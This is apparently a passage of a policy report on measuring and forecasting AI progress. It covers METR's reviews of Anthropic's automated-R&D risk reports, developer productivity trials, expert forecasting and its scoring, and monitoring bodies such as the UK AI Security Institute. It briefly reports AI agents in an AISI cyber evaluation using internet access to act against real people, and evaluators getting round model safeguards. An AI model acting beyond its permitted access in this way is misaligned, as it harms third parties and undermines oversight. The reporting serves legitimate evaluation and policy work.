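Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, and METR has reviewed their sections on automated research. METR (2026) judged in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated, and relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended substantially on non-public evidence,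 including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

The next report came out in August. According to the report, Benzinga (2026) writes, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe that the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate.

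METR also read a private version, which gave the conclusion with less certainty. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

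METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. It disagrees about Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which METR thinks those models may plausibly have crossed.

No available method can settle this, because estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, which is too wide to tell 1.97 from 2. The answer also depends on whether the threshold refers to total progress or only to AI's own contribution. METR's October estimate of total progress is close to two, but AI's contribution is about 1.6 on the rough calculation above. A company could avoid triggering its threshold by choosing the more convenient definition, unless the threshold came with a stated method and a rule for uncertain cases. An early-warning threshold should probably count as crossed when the developer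 can no longer show that it is below it, since a false alarm at that stage does less harm than a missed warning.

The delay is also a problem. The public learned of METR's doubts on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models in question. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about seven months.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

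By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

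These findings need not contradict METR's. The two companies may be moving at different speeds, and METR's lower factor of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with some of them not having sped up. The indexes also differ, so the choice of tests could partly explain why one shows a steady line and the other a bend. The easiest way to test these explanations would be for the same evaluators to apply the same method at both companies.

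Google DeepMind's public position has not been entirely consistent either. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November 2026) reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. That may reflect a change since October or looser wording. An interview is weaker evidence than an index, and a government could not base a decision on either without seeing the data.

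### Why feeling faster is poor evidence

Companies often ask their researchers how much AI helps them. METR has good experimental evidence that people answer this question badly.

In a trial that ran from February to June 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools, and it compared how long the work took. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts expected a cut of 38% to 39%, according to a summary carried by the mathematics education channel 3Blue1Brown. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

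METR describes the slowdown as a snapshot of early 2025 in one setting, and AI tools have improved greatly since. The gap between how much developers think AI speeds them up and its measured effect will probably last longer than the slowdown. Waiting for a model or correcting its code may feel like less effort than writing the code, even when it takes longer.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but it could not get a reliable answer. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain what went wrong:

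- More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI.
- METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who was willing to join.
- Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so the time they recorded for each task was unreliable.

Developers who refuse to work without AI can bias the trial. Suppose AI saves half of all developers 40% of their time and saves the others nothing, for an average saving of 20%. If everyone in the first half refuses to work without AI, only the second half takes part and the trial measures no saving. Becker and colleagues therefore think their results probably understate the benefit. As AI becomes more useful, these trials become harder to run, so the best method for measuring productivity may fail when governments most need it.

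Surveys are easier to run but have other weaknesses. METR faulted the February survey at Anthropic for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to evidence that people judge such gains poorly. The mean can also mislead. Heavy users of AI reported a median gain of twofold and a mean of more than threefold in an earlier Anthropic document, relayed by the LessWrong commenter wunan, so a few very large answers must have pulled up the mean.

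By October 2026, the claimed speedups were much larger. In informal Slack polls described by Brinsa, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and those most enthusiastic about AI may have been the most likely to vote.

Even an accurate figure for personal productivity would not show how fast AI is progressing. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, suggests a strict interpretation of an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, under which AI would have to be as useful as having every technical employee work four hours in each hour, at everything from coding to meetings. Redwood considered a gain of that size very unlikely. Workers can easily become four times faster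 at a task that AI does well without becoming four times faster at their whole job.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, describes the general problem:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that goes on work AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose half the time needed to develop a model goes on such work and half on waiting for training runs. If the first half becomes 12 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8. That is close to METR's estimate, so the polls and the index could both be roughly right. The speed-up depends heavily on the size of the bottleneck. If waiting took only a tenth of the original time (f = 0.9), the same gain would make development almost six times as fast.

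### Lines of code

Counts of code don't rely on what people believe, but they measure quantity, and AI has made code much easier to produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code as they had in earlier years. The company wrote that this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

The figure has since grown. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. The baselines differ, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. If code output were a good indicator of research speed, progress would be many times faster, but METR estimates that it is about twice as fast.

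Some of the extra code may need more work. When METR ran an AI agent on a few tasks from its 2025 trial, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. Current models are far better, but people still have to check their code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. If reviewers respond by checking less carefully, code output will rise and quality may fall.

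Tests of what the code does are more informative. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic regularly asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. These results still cover only selected tasks, and a 52-fold gain on one program does not make training a frontier model 52 times cheaper. For ordinary work, a company could report how many AI-written changes reviewers accept and how many later prove defective, which is one of the metrics Chan and colleagues propose. If the defect rate stayed level as output grew, the growth would be much better evidence of faster research.

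## Surveys of experts and forecasts

The measures described so far all show past progress, even if it is only a few weeks old. A government that needs two years to pass a law or train inspectors also has to estimate what AI and robots will be able to do by then.

Experts often disagree. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) recounts how, in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts held fundamentally different views of how the cold war was going and what would happen next. Tetlock went on to collect predictions and score them, which remains the best way to find out whose forecasts deserve attention. Foreign policy experts now seem similarly divided about AI. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported that they disagreed on almost everything about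 AI in 2035, although almost all thought governments were failing to keep pace.

### Methods of forecasting

The simplest way to forecast is to extend a measured trend. Early in 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, extrapolated METR's time horizon in two ways. On the long-run trend, AI would be able to do week-long projects by the late 2020s. On the recent, faster trend, it might do so by late 2026 or early 2027. The best models could do projects of roughly that length in November 2026, so the faster trend was more accurate. When the forecasts were made, however, there were only a few data points for choosing between the two trends.

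Surveys draw on people who know the technology. Researchers may know of obstacles or new ideas that have not yet affected any trend. Few of them have practised forecasting, though, and people who choose to work on AI may be more optimistic about it than others.

In a forecasting tournament, participants forecast many questions with definite answers and near deadlines, and the organisers reward accuracy. The organisers can then give more weight to superforecasters, the people with the best records. Prediction markets reward accuracy through betting. Both methods work less well for distant events, because few people want to tie up money for decades and because a vague idea such as general AI has to be turned into a question with a checkable answer. Between 2020 and early 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their median date for general AI from about 2070 to about 2033, but the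 site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of the term.

Planners can use scenarios without assigning probabilities. They describe one possible sequence of events in detail and work out what they would do at each stage. *AI 2027*, a prominent scenario published in April 2025, follows AI from the systems of that time to the automation of AI research.

### Scoring a forecast

If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, the forecast may still have been a good one. Scorers therefore look at many forecasts together, often using the Brier score:

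Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The scorer averages the results over all questions. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose three people each give the same probability for all of ten events, and eight of the events happen.

| Probability given | Score for each event that happens | Score for each that does not | Average |
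|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The person who said 80% does best and is also well calibrated, meaning that events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. In this case, someone who is too cautious does as badly as someone who is too sure.

Forecasters can't build a track record on the arrival of general AI, because it can arrive only once. Researchers can test them on nearer questions, but skill at those may not carry over. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. After months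 of structured discussion during the tournament, however, the groups still disagreed substantially about the long-term risks of AI. Their short-term scores therefore give little reason to prefer either group's view of those risks.

### What AI researchers expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes what was then the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023 with 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by 2047. The survey defined this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

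Another question concerned the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so this should happen at about the same time as machines become able to do every task. But the combined answers gave full automation a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Before answering, these respondents had considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have brought more obstacles to mind.

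The form of the question also mattered. Half the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance after fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate, so they gave them equal weight. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the result also depends on how the analyst fits a curve to each person's three answers and how they combine the curves.

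A single date such as 2047 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the question asked. Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers had changed their minds, but this does not show that they had become better forecasters.

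Some of the individual milestones can now be checked. In 2023 the researchers gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing mathematical problem within 27 years, and robots even odds of being able to install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years. The mathematical example in the survey was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven chosen in 2000 that each carry a $1 million prize. AI solved one in September 2026, while robots still struggle to assemble furniture. A government that planned by the researchers' answers would have prepared for the two changes in the wrong order.

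Older forecasts were not good either. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and from earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to place the date 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing. The sample is small and many of the predictions were vague, but the study is a good reason not to trust a date just because an expert gave it.

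### Eighteen months of forecasts

More recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares what several groups predicted with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

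| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
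| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress than most forecasters, but he still underestimated it on FrontierMath. He expected scores to reach 97% only in 2030, and they came close to that more than three years early. This was partly because progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster rate would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued.

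The other reason was that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so equal improvements in a model do not add equal numbers of points. If the odds of solving a problem (the ratio of successes to failures) double at regular intervals, a score of 2% becomes 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57% and 72%. A forecaster who saw the rise from 2% to 4% and expected two more points each time would soon be forecasting far too low.

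The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters, because in October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already be proved too low but not yet too high. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of frontier AI companies may turn out to be too high. However, this cannot explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath. When the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress, and one group of superforecasters was furthest off. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* gives a still more extreme example, from a survey taken before OpenAI announced its o3 model. The median forecaster predicted a FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 that o3 had already beaten by the end of 2024.

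Forecasters made larger errors on test scores than on AI's effects on the world. Superforecasters' revenue forecasts were off by only a few months, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

The record of AI's champions looks worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks what it considers the loudest public claims. By September, only one of the five claims it had settled had come true. Loud claims are usually bold, so they are a poor sample of forecasts in general. Some of the misses were also narrower than the verdicts suggest. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's own code in September 2026, so the prediction came true at one company less than a year late.

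### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Todd made several of these forecasts as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and asks its members new questions every month. The members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public.

In the panel's first paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter at 30%. AI succeeded 14 years before the deadline, which gives Brier scores of 0.04 for 81%, 0.16 for 60% and 0.49 for 30%. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027, which scores 0.86. One event cannot show who forecasts best, because events to which a well-calibrated forecaster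 assigns a 30% chance still happen three times in ten.

About half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A minister who relies on one well-qualified adviser could therefore get quite different advice from another. Still, the vast majority of the forecasts predicted much slower progress than AI company leaders do when they warn that superintelligence is imminent.

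Some of the questions will be hard to score. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, though a reader argued that it misreported the answers to this question. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes every human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer. AI could easily do one of these things without the others, and it would then be unclear how to score the forecasts.

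The panel can also help monitor progress by repeating its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth round, the first in which the panel did this. Sound forecasters should revise their estimates upwards about as often as downwards, because they cannot know in advance which way new evidence will point. A group that keeps revising in the same direction is probably reacting too slowly, and its current forecast may need correcting in that direction too.

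### Driverless cars

The same correction would have made forecasts about driverless cars worse. Company leaders made several confident predictions with dates attached:

- In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years.
- In August 2016 Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride services by 2021.
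- In September 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years.
- In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

In October 2020, eight years after Brin's prediction, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened fully driverless rides to the public in only part of the Phoenix area. Ford stopped backing its driverless venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Waymo's fleet of about 2,500 cars in late 2025 was one four-hundredth the size of the fleet Musk had expected Tesla to have in 2020.

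These forecasts were about a service that works in public, which is much harder to achieve than a good test result. A car that can handle 99% of journeys still needs a driver, because nobody knows in advance which journeys will be in the other 1%. Before the driver can be removed, the car must cope with rare events, and engineers may need millions of miles of driving to discover them. The cars also need permission to operate, maintenance, and somebody to take responsibility for accidents.

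The comparison between the two records is imperfect because the optimists about cars were executives with products to promote, while the people who most underestimated AI software were superforecasters and the public. But executives were too optimistic about both technologies, by months for software and by years for cars. Officials should therefore be wary of correcting every forecast in the same way. It seems reasonable to expect test scores to rise faster than the consensus forecast, and to be more sceptical of predicted dates for robots working reliably among the public.

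### What limits prediction

Better forecasters would make fewer of these mistakes, but some obstacles would remain. The RAND review covers four of these obstacles. It summarises published work and adds no new data. AI models drafted most of the text, and researchers directed the drafting and checked the result.

Extrapolation assumes that past trends will continue, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Some experts think that more compute and data will be enough to produce general AI by the early 2030s. Others think general AI will need new methods, which could delay it until the 2050s or later. Past trends are consistent with both views, and will remain so until developers reach a limit or pass the point where the sceptics expected one. Developers may also run short of good public text, which by one estimate they will have used up between 2026 and 2032. It is not yet clear whether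 artificial data can replace it.

Automating AI research makes progress harder to predict because its pace then depends partly on progress already made, so small differences in assumptions grow quickly. If AI makes research 10% faster each year than the year before, the field makes 6.1 years' worth of progress in five years, measured at the starting rate. If the yearly increase is 50%, it makes 13.2 years' worth. Experts disagree by far more than this. Some think AI that can do nearly all of the research could make years of progress in months or weeks, while others think much more capable systems could still be a decade or more away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of the panel designed around this question.

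Outsiders may be trying to predict things that already exist in secret, such as unreleased models. They may also not know who has access to a benchmark. OpenAI had paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day the company announced o3's result. A forecaster who knew about the arrangement might reasonably have predicted a higher score.

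The last obstacle is that test scores are only weakly linked to effects. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), but it is still hard to predict how long AI will take to affect the wider economy. A computer scientist who expects general AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, but officials comparing their forecasts might think they disagree.

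Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the whole industry, since firms knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up. Predictions that powerful AI is close may similarly attract money and researchers, and so bring it closer. In their review, Sarma and colleagues treat the move towards earlier dates as a robust signal because it appears in surveys, markets and models. However, forecasters often know each other and read the same news, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

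### Monitoring without prediction

A government can respond to a change it did not predict if it notices the change soon enough. The RAND review describes the goal as "not to predict with precision but to reduce the risk of surprise".

Observers can decide in advance which results would show that the pace of progress had changed. Earlier in 2026, when it was unclear whether Claude Mythos Preview marked the start of an acceleration, Todd listed what to watch over the next three months. His list included whether the next one or two major models were above the trend on Epoch's index, whether Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent pace, and whether the price of compute kept rising. Observers can use such a list without predicting when general AI will arrive, and it makes inconvenient results harder to explain away.

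Forecasts still help identify surprising results, because a result can be surprising only if somebody has recorded what they expected. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, and that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a slightly more cautious account of a competition run by Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

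Language models have improved at forecasting faster than even people in the field expected. In August 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville judged that they could not compete with the best human forecasters, and doubted that they were the right tool for forecasting. A year later, de Neufville was working with an AI forecasting company and thought the models were close to competing with the best humans (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

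Officials could now request hundreds of forecasts every month and look into the ones that turn out badly wrong. It is less clear that AI can make good conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if a government took a particular step. Policymakers need these forecasts most, because they cannot work out from a 20% chance of an event whether a given decision would make it more or less likely.

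Governments can use scenarios to prepare a response without a forecast. Defence planners decide what they would do in a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. In 2024 exercises on general AI, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined general AI and how much time they thought they had. Such exercises can show officials which decisions depend on timing and which powers or staff they would lack in an emergency.

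Sarma and colleagues also suggest events that should make planners reconsider their assumptions, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They do not want these events to trigger a fixed response. AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, such as professional exams, without much change in policy, and people will dispute what the next one means. But governments can easily delay if there is no fixed response.

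Preparing for a scenario also costs money that a government could spend on present problems, and a sufficiently frightening scenario can justify almost any expense. Some preparations are useful in most scenarios. Skilled evaluators and better data on AI, for example, would be worth having whether general AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. But strict rules that make sense only if it arrives soon could hold back useful products and favour large companies for decades if it does not. Before adopting such rules, a government has to estimate, at least roughly, how likely the scenario is.

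## Who does the monitoring, and with what powers

How much a government can do with measures and forecasts depends partly on the institutions that produce them. These institutions can be compared by who funds them, what information their staff may see, how often they report, and who has to respond. The US Congress ran an early institution of this kind for two decades and then closed it.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

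Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to provide early indications of the good and bad effects of new technologies. Members had complained for years that their technical advice came from the President's agencies, often from the same people who were asking Congress for money.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA had strong legal powers. Federal agencies had to give it information on request, and its governing board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. The board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. Only the board, a committee chair, or OTA's director in consultation with the board could start a study. OTA issued about 750 publications. Its main reports described the options without recommending one, so nobody had to act on them.

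The Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 stopped the funding. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995) reported that the closure saved $22 million a year and ended all 200 jobs. Critics made three main complaints:

- OTA duplicated the work of other bodies. Ron Packard, who argued for the closure in the House, accepted that OTA had "done a good job" but thought those bodies could take over.
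- It was slow. Reports could take 18 months or more, and some came out after Congress had already made its decision.
- It was biased. Conservatives objected most strongly to its critical study of President Reagan's missile defence plan.

The complaint about duplication looks weak in hindsight. Congress at first relied more on the National Academies, which advise the government on science, but only briefly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, then took on some of the work and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. Defenders of OTA also argue that outside bodies do a different job, since the National Academies usually try to agree on a recommendation, while many members of Congress want to see the options and choose for themselves. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay from the time of the closure, notes that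 critics had raised very similar concerns before OTA existed, so OTA's record cannot have been the only reason for them.

The complaint about slowness is more serious, especially for AI. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 32-fold during an 18-month study. OTA offered briefings and shorter papers during its studies, but a body that monitors AI would need to make frequent updates its main product.

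On missile defence, Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, replied that OTA had simply found that the technology would not work as claimed. Bias is hard to distinguish from an unwelcome finding, and a board split equally between the parties did not settle the matter. Democrats had controlled the House from OTA's start until 1995, and some Republicans saw the agency as a source of arguments for liberal policies. OTA's powers to obtain information did not protect it from Congress, which funded it.

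Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and could revive the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out.

### Today's monitors

No organisation now does OTA's job for AI alone. Several national, international and private bodies share the work, on very different terms.

| Body | Who pays | What it may see | How often it reports | Who must respond |
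|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | British government | Unreleased models, if developers agree | Irregularly | Nobody |
| CAISSI (US) | US government | Unreleased models, if developers agree | Stopped publishing its safety reports in 2026 | Nobody |
| AI Office (EU) | European Union | Documents and models, by legal right | No regular series on the pace of AI | Developers, when it uses its powers |
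| OECD | Member governments | Public data and voluntary submissions | Continuously, through databases | Nobody |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Mainly the British government | Mostly published research | Yearly, with updates | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel | UN and voluntary contributions | Mostly published research | Yearly, with short briefs | Nobody, though governments discuss its report |
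| AI Index | Stanford University and sponsors | Public and commercial data | Yearly | Nobody |
| Epoch AI | Mainly donors | Public data and its own tests | Continuously | Nobody |
| METR | Donors | Whatever a developer agrees to show | Several times a year | Nobody |

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its institute in November 2023 to test frontier models before and after release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting excellent technical staff despite paying less than companies. Ten other countries have created similar bodies.

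For two years, the UK's AI Security Institute shared its evaluation results mainly with the government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. By the end of that period, it had evaluated more than 30 models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave the public a first overview of the results, covering cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) lists the intended uses, which include informing policy and guiding work with developers.

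Some of the institute's measurements now form a series. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister for AI told Parliament in September that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The most recent models were substantially above that trend. The institute had published the figure in May, so at that rate the length would have almost doubled again by the time of the minister's statement.

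The AI Security Institute has also tracked how far openly published models lag behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. The gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, but has since narrowed to between 4 and 7 months. This is useful for policy because it shows how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with a newly discovered capability.

Testing carries risks too. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most evaluation work around the end of September. A country that relies on one testing body can therefore lose some of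 its best evidence for weeks when something goes wrong there.

The institute also cannot compel a company to share a model or change one. In the June 2026 House of Lords debate *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, a peer complained that Anthropic had released its Fable 5 and Mythos models even though the institute had found ways round their safeguards before launch. The peer wanted the institute to be able to delay or prevent such launches. The public cannot judge whether this release was unwise without test results showing how serious the flaws were and how many Anthropic had fixed.

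Pressure for legal powers has grown since. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a regulator that could demand access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In October the government proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in British policy, including no power to obtain models, no mandatory incident reports and weak protection for whistleblowers.

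If Britain compelled developers to give access for testing, it could lose some of their goodwill. Most frontier developers are American, and one that objected could delay its British launch or provide only the minimum help. But an institute that depends on goodwill has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies it tests. A legal right of access would at least prevent a developer from ending the testing because it disliked the results.

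### The American centre and the National Security Agency

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also tests models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that evaluators could see what a model could do if someone got round its protections.

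The centre's position has since weakened. By November, when ABC News carried the Associated Press investigation *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the government had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why.

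Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. Statistical offices protect themselves from similar pressure by announcing publication dates in advance, which makes it obvious when someone has held back a figure. AI testing bodies could do the same without revealing secrets.

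A separate American scheme gives the main decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains President Trump's order of 2 June, which sets out the process:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and a threshold for the most advanced ones.
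2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models exceed it. The order calls these "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss important risks if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

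Secrecy makes the voluntary framework harder to check. The government finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch a mistake. It proposes federally funded research centres as outside assessors, which already work on classified projects and do not depend on money from AI developers. This would add time and cost, but it seems a reasonable way to check a secret threshold without publishing the test questions.

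Open measurement continues elsewhere in the American government. In July, NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, introduced an AI evaluation platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

### The EU and China

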